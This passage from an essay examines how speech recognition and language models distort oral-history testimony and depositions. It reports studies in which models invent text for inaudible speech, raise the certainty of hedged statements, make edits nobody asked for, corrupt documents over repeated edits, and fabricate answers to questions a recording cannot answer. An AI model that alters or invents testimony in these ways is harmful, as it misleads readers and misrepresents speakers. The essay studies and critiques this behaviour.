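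Of these writers, Chris Pandza is the most optimistic about computers. His article "Healthy Distance", also in the *Oral History Review*, argues that software can give a curator an overview of a collection that leads to closer listening. Pandza writes in *New article on using AI to organize and curate large collections* that he bases this on five years of projects, including the Obama Presidency Oral History. That archive has more than 1,100 hours of recordings, according to Columbia Magazine's *Obama Presidency Oral History Archive is Now Available* (2026). Hearing them all would take over six months at eight hours every working day.

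Some distance is unavoidable with a collection this size, so the value of an overview depends on how people use it. A historian who uses a map of themes to find ten interviews she would otherwise have missed will know the collection better, but the critics are right if she quotes the map and never opens an interview. Pandza helped to build the archives he writes about, so a study of how readers use them would be stronger evidence than his account.

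### Holocaust testimony

Holocaust deniers have long used small mistakes in survivors' testimony to dismiss whole accounts, so errors in these transcripts are unusually dangerous.

Suppose a Hungarian survivor says that she arrived at Auschwitz in May 1944, and speech recognition software transcribes the month as "March". German troops occupied Hungary only in the second half of March, and mass deportations began in May. A Holocaust denier could quote the archive's transcript as proof that she made the story up. Anyone who played the recording could quickly hear the error, but a screenshot of the transcript could circulate without the recording.

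Survivors also make their own mistakes about dates and places, as all witnesses do. If a language model silently corrected them, anyone who compared the transcript with the recording could accuse the archive of doctoring evidence. Columbia avoids this by leaving a wrong date in place and adding the right one beside it.

Summaries may cause subtler problems. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, report in a chapter of *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026) that language models often describe well-documented events accurately, but also leave out important details at random, soften the language and turn atrocities into stories of hope with a moral. They studied general accounts of history, so their findings don't show that a model would do this to one person's interview. But it's reasonable to test for this, because if a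 survivor ends her interview by saying that nothing good came of it, the summary shouldn't be about resilience.

Dimensions in Testimony, a USC Shoah Foundation system that the paper discusses, lets museum visitors put questions to a recorded survivor. Software chooses each reply from a large set of answers the survivor recorded in advance. It might choose an answer that doesn't fit the question, but the words are always the survivor's own, whereas a chatbot that plays Anne Frank can produce sentences she never wrote.

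Around 2000, people who searched for "Did the Holocaust really happen?" tended to find denial sites, because trusted institutions hadn't thought to answer such a question. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum expanded its online material and worked with Google to make it easier to find. Many people now ask a chatbot instead of searching, and may never open the museum's page.

### Is an imperfect transcript better than none?

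Archives with large backlogs often argue that a flawed machine transcript is better than none. They can't afford to have people transcribe everything, so most interviews will have either a machine transcript or no transcript. Without a transcript, deaf people can't use the recording and nobody can search it. A flawed one lets people find and read interviews they would otherwise never know existed, and the archive can correct the errors later.

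Accessibility law adds to the pressure on archives to provide descriptions, and was the reason Montana State needed its abstracts. Ridge notes that some organisations may feel that even a possibly inaccurate description is better than none. She suggests recording which entries are only "good enough for the time", so that somebody can improve them.

The argument depends on readers knowing what they are reading. A historian who sees the label "unchecked machine transcript" will probably be suspicious of an odd sentence, but without the label she has no reason to be. The argument also depends on the archive making corrections. An archive that couldn't afford to transcribe its backlog may not be able to afford to review the transcripts either, and once every interview has one, the work will look finished.

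The weakest assumption is that readers can go back to the audio. Many hearing readers won't, and deaf readers can't, although they are one of the main reasons for making the transcript. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and runs a technology programme at Gallaudet University, told Burke and Schellmann that deaf people cannot identify fabrications "hidden amongst all this other text". W3C, which sets web standards, considers automatic captions insufficient unless somebody has confirmed that they are fully accurate.

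Readers get most of the benefit of a quick transcript, but the speaker suffers if it contains a crime or an illness she never mentioned. Her grandchildren might find the error by searching for her name.

The argument for unchecked transcripts is strong for finding interviews but weak for quoting them. An archive can use an unchecked transcript to power its search, link each result to the matching moment in the recording, and warn readers against quoting the text without listening. For deaf readers, it should offer to check transcripts on request, starting with the most used interviews. No public transcript may well be better than an unchecked one if the audio no longer exists or the interview could endanger or shame somebody.

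If software has misspelled the name of a village throughout, a reader who searches for the correct spelling will find nothing and may conclude that nobody mentioned the village. A note about names that the software tends to misspell would help.

### Consent, correction and withdrawal

Someone interviewed in 1985 agreed to be taped and perhaps to have a typist transcribe the tape. They can't have foreseen that an archive would send the recording to a software company, or that it might be used to train a model. A release form that allows "any educational use" may cover this legally, but it doesn't show that the person would have agreed to it.

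For new interviews, an archive should ask for separate consent to transcribe the recording on its own computers, send it to an outside company, publish an AI summary and use the interview to train a model. Many people might agree to transcription on the archive's computers but refuse model training. Ontario's university libraries are examining whether they can host Whisper on their own shared servers, according to OCUL, which would let an archive offer transcription without sending recordings to an outside company.

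Archives shouldn't promise more control than they have. A librarian at a European university told Ridge that its oral histories were behind a login, but that browsers had begun offering to transcribe them. A speaker who refuses AI processing should know that a reader's own software might do it anyway.

When the speaker has died, relatives or a community may be the right people to ask. The University of South Dakota holds about 2,000 interviews with members of more than fifty tribal nations, mostly recorded between 1966 and 2008. Its former curator, Sam Herley, worked with tribal preservation officers to return and preserve the interviews and to decide on access. The university could make decisions about AI with the same officers.

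Oral historians let speakers correct or restrict their interviews whenever possible, and AI makes this harder. If the mill worker asks the archive to close the passage about her foreman, staff have to remove it from the public recording, the transcript, the captions, the summary and the search index. They can find every copy only if the archive has documented which texts came from which recording. They also have to apply any correction she makes to all of these versions, or the summary will keep repeating the error.

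If an outside company has already trained a model on an interview, the archive probably can't get a passage from it back. The archive should therefore tell the speaker about that use before it releases the recording, while she can still refuse.

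## What faithful assistance would require of a model

Labels and human checks both come after the software has changed something. They would have less to do if the model made fewer changes in the first place and showed the ones it made. Each kind of distortion implies a rule for a model that handles testimony:

- Mark what is inaudible and don't fill it in.
- Keep hedges, negations, tense and who said what.
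- Make only the edits somebody asked for, and list every one.
- Link each sentence of a summary to the passage it came from, and say what the summary leaves out.
- Ask when an instruction could mean two things.

### One passage, handled badly and well

In this invented example, a former cannery worker describes a fire. A forklift on the recording drowns out a man's name: "The fire was, um, the spring after the strike, I think. Mr (forklift) told us the back gate was locked. No, not locked, he said it was stuck. I never tried it myself."

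An archivist asks for a full verbatim transcript, a cleanup that removes only the fillers, and a short summary.

| | Poor output | Faithful output |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | "The fire was, um, the spring after the strike, I think. Mr Harris told us the back gate was locked. No, not locked, he said it was stuck. I never tried it myself." | "The fire was, um, the spring after the strike, I think. Mr [inaudible, 04:12] told us the back gate was locked. No, not locked, he said it was stuck. I never tried it myself." |
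| Cleanup | "The fire was in the spring of 1985. Mr Harris told us the back gate was locked. I never tried it myself." | "The fire was the spring after the strike, I think. Mr [inaudible, 04:12] told us the back gate was locked. No, not locked, he said it was stuck. I never tried it myself." Changes: deleted "um" (04:08). |
| Summary | In spring 1985, workers couldn't escape a fire because Mr Harris had locked the back gate. | She thinks the fire was in the spring after the strike (04:08). A man whose name is inaudible told the workers that the back gate was stuck (04:12). She never tried it herself (04:19). Left out: she first said "locked", then corrected it. |

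The only fault in the poor transcript is the name "Harris", which looks as reliable as every other word. The faithful transcript leaves a gap there and gives the time on the tape, so somebody who worked at the cannery can listen to that second and perhaps supply the name.

The archivist asked only for fillers to be removed, but the poor cleanup makes three more changes. It turns "the spring after the strike" into a year, which requires guessing which strike the speaker meant. It drops "I think", and it resolves her self-correction by keeping the word she took back. The faithful cleanup leaves the self-correction alone because it isn't a filler. If the archivist had asked for self-corrections to be resolved, the right sentence would be "he said it was stuck".

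A model that writes the summary from the poor cleanup can't recover the word "stuck". It also changes something Mr Harris said about the gate into a claim that he locked it, and adds that people couldn't get out. The speaker never accused anybody of locking the gate, but the record now has Mr Harris doing something that may be a crime.

The faithful summary is about as long as the passage, which would be impractical for a two-hour interview. A summary of an interview that long has to omit far more, so noting what it left out matters more.

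### Leaving a gap

Human transcribers already have rules for unclear speech. *VAANI* (2026), a project to record India's languages, instructs transcribers to write a word only if they can hear and understand it. They mark a word "inaudible" if the problem is the recording and "unintelligible" if it is the way the person spoke. The distinction is useful because a better copy of the recording might fill the first kind of gap, while the second may need someone who knows the speaker.

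Software can learn to leave gaps. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, trained the smallest version of Whisper to write a placeholder where it would otherwise have made a mistake. They then trained it further with a score that rewards correct words and penalises errors:

$$R = \frac{C - g}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of words spoken and $C$ is the number the software got right. The penalty $g$ adds 1 for every wrong, missing or invented word, but only $\alpha$ for a word covered by a placeholder. To set $\alpha$, the researchers asked 42 people whether a transcript with errors or one with gaps seemed more reliable. From the answers, they estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.51, so a gap counts about half as much as a wrong word.

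That value encourages too much guessing for testimony. Suppose a guess at an unclear name has probability $p$ of being right. A guess scores $p - (1-p)$ on average and a gap scores $-0.51$, so guessing scores better whenever $p$ is above about 25%. A model that maximises this score would write down a name that is nearly three times as likely to be wrong as right. If a wrong name scored $-9$ instead of $-1$, the model would score best by guessing only when it was at least 85% likely to be right. Huang and colleagues do say that developers should set $\alpha$ to suit the use.

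Training with placeholders helped most on difficult audio. On recordings that mix English and Mandarin, the score rose from -0.11 to 0.48, though part of the gain came from the model getting more words right. On clean audiobooks it rose only from 0.86 to 0.88. *Grounded in Sound* (2026) describes another approach, which uses a second model to assess the sound and penalise unsupported words during training. This reduced invented text where speech was weak, without making the model being trained go silent everywhere.

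Most products, if they address likely errors at all, use a simpler method that relies on the confidence score speech recognition gives each word. Huang and colleagues replaced every low-scoring word with a placeholder, and it barely helped. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested the scores of nine speech recognition systems. Even with the best threshold for each transcript, the scores missed about half the errors, and about half the words they flagged were correct. The scores also can't flag a word the software left out, such as "not", because only transcribed words have scores.

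Kuhn and colleagues then had 36 people correct transcripts while the audio played. They removed 47% of the errors without underlining and 48% with doubtful words underlined. They weren't allowed to replay the audio, so underlining might help more when a reviewer takes the time to listen again.

Confidence scores are least trustworthy in noisy passages, where a reviewer most needs them. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports that under heavy noise, 10% to 20% of Whisper's tokens were wrong yet had a confidence score above 0.7. A small add-on program that lowers suspicious scores cut the average share of these confident errors in the noisiest recordings from 11.1% to 6.6%.

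Asking a model whether it transcribed a recording correctly doesn't work well. *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026) reports that language models with audio input are poor at assessing their own transcriptions, but that signals inside the part of the model that processes sound predict the errors much better than its answers do.

A model needs the same restraint when it writes summaries or completes forms, because both have blanks to fill. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) asked two systems questions that a recording didn't answer, and told them they could say so. The system that took in the audio directly still answered 69.8% of these questions, and the one that read a Whisper transcript answered 67.7%. Repeating the question wouldn't have exposed the problem. When the researchers sampled ten replies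 from the first system, it did the same thing all ten times on 92% of the unanswerable questions, usually inventing an answer.

Both systems are small and a couple of years old. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has found that leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they can't answer a factual question correctly. This suggests that developers can reduce guessing, though the test doesn't measure transcription.

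### Doubt, and who is speaking

Language models often change how certain a sentence sounds when they rewrite it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, which the researchers had checked against human readers, judged whether each result expressed more or less certainty than the original. The level of certainty changed in 12.5% to 75% of sentences, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

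The models did worst on hedged sentences. When a scientific finding was tentative, four of the five models made it sound more certain in 50% to 75% of cases. Larger models weren't reliably better.

Instructions help, but only modestly. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same level of certainty, the share of paraphrases that changed a scientific finding fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining changes were about as likely to weaken a claim as to strengthen it. That is an improvement on average, but it doesn't help a witness whose "I think" has been removed.

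Repeated rewriting can increase distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An interview that is cleaned up, summarised and catalogued goes through several such rewrites.

But when the models paraphrased or simplified whole radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of the sentences changed in certainty. The researchers had validated that measurement less thoroughly, but the single sentences included an unusually large share of hedged ones, so the lower figure may well be closer to what happens to an ordinary document. None of these figures measures how often a rewrite loses a "not" or reports a plan as a completed act.

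A rewrite can also make the speaker less present in her own story. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal narratives, some from oral histories, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asked to improve or simply rewrite the stories, all three models used "I" and "my" less, removed contractions, and cut words that give reasons, such as "because". Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the effects by 32% but didn't reverse any general tendency. It did more to stop the models from adding flourishes than from taking things out.

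The user's words can end up in the testimony too. Suppose an archivist pastes in an interview, types "I think she means her brother" underneath and asks for a tidier version. The model has to recognise that the remark isn't the speaker's. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) tested 20 models on inputs like this. When markers surrounded the pasted text and the models were told to keep everything else out, the researchers detected no user comments in the output of ten models. The instruction also broke one model's edits to computer code in 16 of 50 cases, half of them because the model had copied the markers into the code.

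### Repairs that break correct words

Many products have a language model correct the raw transcript before anyone sees it. Developers usually judge this step by the word error rate, which can hide a lot of damage. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, split the change in the error rate into its parts:

$$\Delta\text{WER} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{damaged} + \text{insertions removed}}{W}$$

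$W$ is the number of words in the reference transcript, and a positive result is an improvement. If a corrector repairs 20 words in a 1,000-word interview and damages 15, the error rate falls by half a percentage point, but 15 of the speaker's words that were transcribed correctly are now wrong.

In one study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, corrected its own transcripts of single utterances. Without the audio, it introduced an error into 13% to 32% of the utterances it had already transcribed perfectly, depending on the recordings, compared with 1% to 3% when it had the audio. Some of the changes counted as errors were only spacing, such as "post operative" for "postoperative", but in medical dictation the model also changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

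Correcting a transcript without the audio can make a mistake harder to see. Whisper transcribed "oxiconazole", an antifungal, as "oxyconosol", which a pharmacist would query. Gemini, working without the audio, changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller. When it had the audio, it gave the right drug.

A second model, Voxtral, rarely changed anything when given only the text, and adding the audio didn't consistently reduce the damage. The instructions also differed between the versions with and without audio. So the safest reading is that audio reduces unnecessary changes by a model that tends to over-correct. This is still a good reason to supply the audio whenever a product uses a model to repair testimony.

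It also helps to tell the corrector which words are in doubt. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), a model without confidence scores replaced a correct "teased" with "asked", a much more common word in its training data. If a child had said "they teased me", that change would remove the complaint. When given the scores, the model tried to correct 75% of the doubtful sentences in one set of recordings and only 20% of the others. In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026), up to 64% of an unguided corrector's edits did harm. Giving it a short memory of past corrections cut the worst figure to 35%, which would still be far too high for a deposition.

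### Edits nobody asked for

A model asked only to correct grammar may also change the meaning. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave models student essays from 2021 and asked for various revisions, including grammar corrections only. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason, from the benefits not outweighing the drawbacks to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits. The models also received a teacher's comments on each essay, which may have encouraged bigger changes than the request alone would have.

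Longer jobs give errors more chances to build up. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including genealogy and subtitles. They asked a model to make a change, such as splitting an organisation's accounts into separate files by category, and then to undo it. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. After one change and its reversal, the three best models had kept 94% to 97% of the content. After ten such pairs, they had lost an average of 25%.

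Most of the damage came in a few rounds of editing, when a document lost at least a tenth of its content each time. Other rounds were nearly perfect, so an archivist who finds no errors in the first three edits still knows little about the fourth. The best models also tended to corrupt content rather than delete it, and corruption is harder to spot.

Local changes were much easier for the models than restructuring, so removing fillers should be safer than regrouping an interview by topic. OpenAI's models also improved from preserving 14.7% of the content to 71.5% in 16 months, and models released since then probably do better still.

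It seems worth telling a model explicitly to leave alone everything it wasn't asked to change. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that this instruction reduced unnecessary changes to computer code, though the result may not apply to testimony. A test for cleanup tools could use the collateral damage rate from *EditPropBench* (2026), the share of sentences needing no change that were changed anyway. If 350 sentences of an interview contain no fillers and a filler-removal tool changes seven of them, its rate is 2%.

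A list of changes lets the archivist see what the model altered. The model shouldn't be the only source of the list, because it may leave out edits it made by accident. An ordinary program can compare the original and edited transcripts and find every changed word. The model can then sort the results, so that "deleted 212 filler words" takes one line and "changed 'locked' to 'stuck'" gets a line of its own.

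Better still, the model could propose deletions and leave a program to carry them out. The program would remove the "um" at 04:08 and couldn't change anything else. This only works if the system prevents the model from rewriting the text itself. When Laban and colleagues gave models tools for editing files and running code, the models mostly kept rewriting whole files, and did slightly worse than without the tools.

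### Links, omissions and questions

A link from a summary sentence to its source, like the page references in a deposition summary, is only useful if the linked passage supports the sentence. Software is getting good at checking this. Fox and colleagues cite a test on summaries of hospital stays in which the judgments of an AI checker with access to the patient's record matched those of clinicians on 93.2% of the statements. A summarising tool could run such a check on every sentence before showing it, and remove or flag any that fail.

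It is harder for a model to report what it left out. A one-page summary of a forty-page interview omits nearly everything, so a complete list of omissions would be too long to be useful, and choosing what to put in a short list takes the same judgement as writing the summary. It would be more reliable to ask the model to report omissions in fixed categories: self-corrections, denials, reasons the speaker gave, and anything the speaker returned to more than once. In the earlier asylum example, the "reasons" category would have included the woman's explanation of why she didn't count the second police visit. Automated judges have been poor at finding omissions, so current systems are further from meeting this requirement than any of the others.

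A user who asks a model to "tidy this up" could want the "ums" removed or the interview rewritten as a magazine article. The model should ask which, and one question is usually enough, such as "Should I keep the speaker's grammar and self-corrections?" If nobody is there to answer, as when an archive processes 2,000 interviews overnight, the model should choose the lightest edit that fits the instruction and state what it assumed.

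*Pardon?* (2026) tests a related skill by masking the crucial words of a spoken question and scoring whether a model guesses or asks the person to repeat them. With archive recordings, a model can't ask the speaker, so it has to mark the gap and ask the archivist.

### Hard cases

**A speaker wants a damaging admission softened.** A man who said "I hit him first" in an interview asks a model to change the transcript to "there was a scuffle". The account is his, he may have put it badly, and oral historians do let speakers correct and delete things. But the man he hit has an interest in the record too, and readers will assume the transcript contains what was said. The model should help him add a dated clarification or ask the archive to close the passage. Either would keep the record honest, unlike the replacement he asked for. If the text is a deposition, the model shouldn't alter it at all,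 and should tell him to speak to his lawyer about the formal procedure for corrections.

Suppose a daughter wants to print her dead mother's memories for the grandchildren, leaving out the first marriage. She probably knows things that make the story clearer, and families have always told their history selectively. But her mother chose to talk about that marriage and can't object to the cut. For a family booklet, the model can help and suggest a line on the first page saying that the daughter has shortened the account. It should be much more reluctant to write new first-person sentences for the mother. If the daughter plans to give the edited version to an archive, the original should go with it. The daughter's corrections, such as "the house was in Leeds", belong in notes under her own name.

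**The speaker uses a slur, or quotes one.** The transcript should keep the word because it is evidence. If a woman describes what a foreman shouted at her, "he insulted me" hides what he did, and if she uses the word herself, it shows something about her. But captions in a school museum will reach children the word targets, so a public version can mask it if the institution asks, as long as the mask is visible. The model shouldn't swap in a milder word, because then nobody can tell that anything is missing.

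A name in testimony could endanger someone. Suppose an asylum applicant names the neighbour who hid her and who still lives in the same town. An official may need the name to check her story, but if the transcript leaks, the neighbour could go to prison. The model should raise this risk without being asked, since the neighbour isn't present to raise it himself. It shouldn't delete the name from the only copy, but it can offer a second version for wider use that replaces the name with "[neighbour A]". It can also point out other details that would identify him, such as being the town's only dentist. Some of these warnings will be unnecessary, but that seems a minor drawback.

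When a model's information contradicts the speaker, the model should leave the speaker's words as they are. The Terni workers, for example, moved a comrade's death from 1949 to 1953. Correcting the date would keep readers from being misled, but the mistake was the most interesting thing in the interviews, and on local matters the speaker may well be right and the model wrong. If the archivist wants facts checked, the model can put the other date in a separate note, with its source. A summary can say "she dates the death to 1953", which is true whichever date is right. Medical notes are different because a wrong dose could hurt somebody. If a patient says she takes 500 mg and her prescription says 50, the note should give both figures and the source of each.

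### What the model can't do alone

Some of these duties belong to the people who build the product or run the institution.

| Duty | Model | Product designer | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible speech | Leaves a marked gap | Provides a gap marker, and forms that accept "unknown" | Keeps the recording so that somebody can fill the gap |
| Editing | Makes only the requested changes | Saves the raw transcript and compares versions automatically | Decides on a style and tells the speaker |
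| Summaries | Cites passages that support each sentence | Makes every link open the audio | Requires staff to follow the links that matter |
| Hard cases | Points out the problem and offers options | Lets a user restrict or mask a passage visibly | Decides, and answers for the decision |

Even a careful model can distort testimony if the product around it is badly designed. If a form requires a DD/MM/YYYY date, "the spring after the strike" won't fit, and either the model or a clerk will invent a day. If a designer gives the cleanup model only the text, it can't check its changes against the recording, which is its best protection against over-correction.

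Designers also choose the training data. For *EuroSpeech*, Pfisterer, Grötschla and colleagues (2025) matched recordings from 22 European parliaments with the official transcripts, which are often not verbatim. The main version of the dataset keeps passages where the official text differs from a speech recognition draft by less than 20% of the characters. This is a sensible way to collect 50,000 hours of speech in languages that have little, and a model trained on the data made far fewer errors. But the data may also teach a model to tidy what people say, unless the developer labels the edited transcripts as edited.

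Institutions should test a product on their own recordings before they buy it. Nesterenko and colleagues show how much an easier test can understate errors. They put the same unanswerable questions to the system that answers questions from Whisper transcripts, and it invented answers to 11.1% of them when a computer-generated voice read the passages and 65.9% when people did. Those people were reading aloud from a page, which is still much easier to transcribe than a frightened witness or a retired cannery worker speaking over machinery noise.
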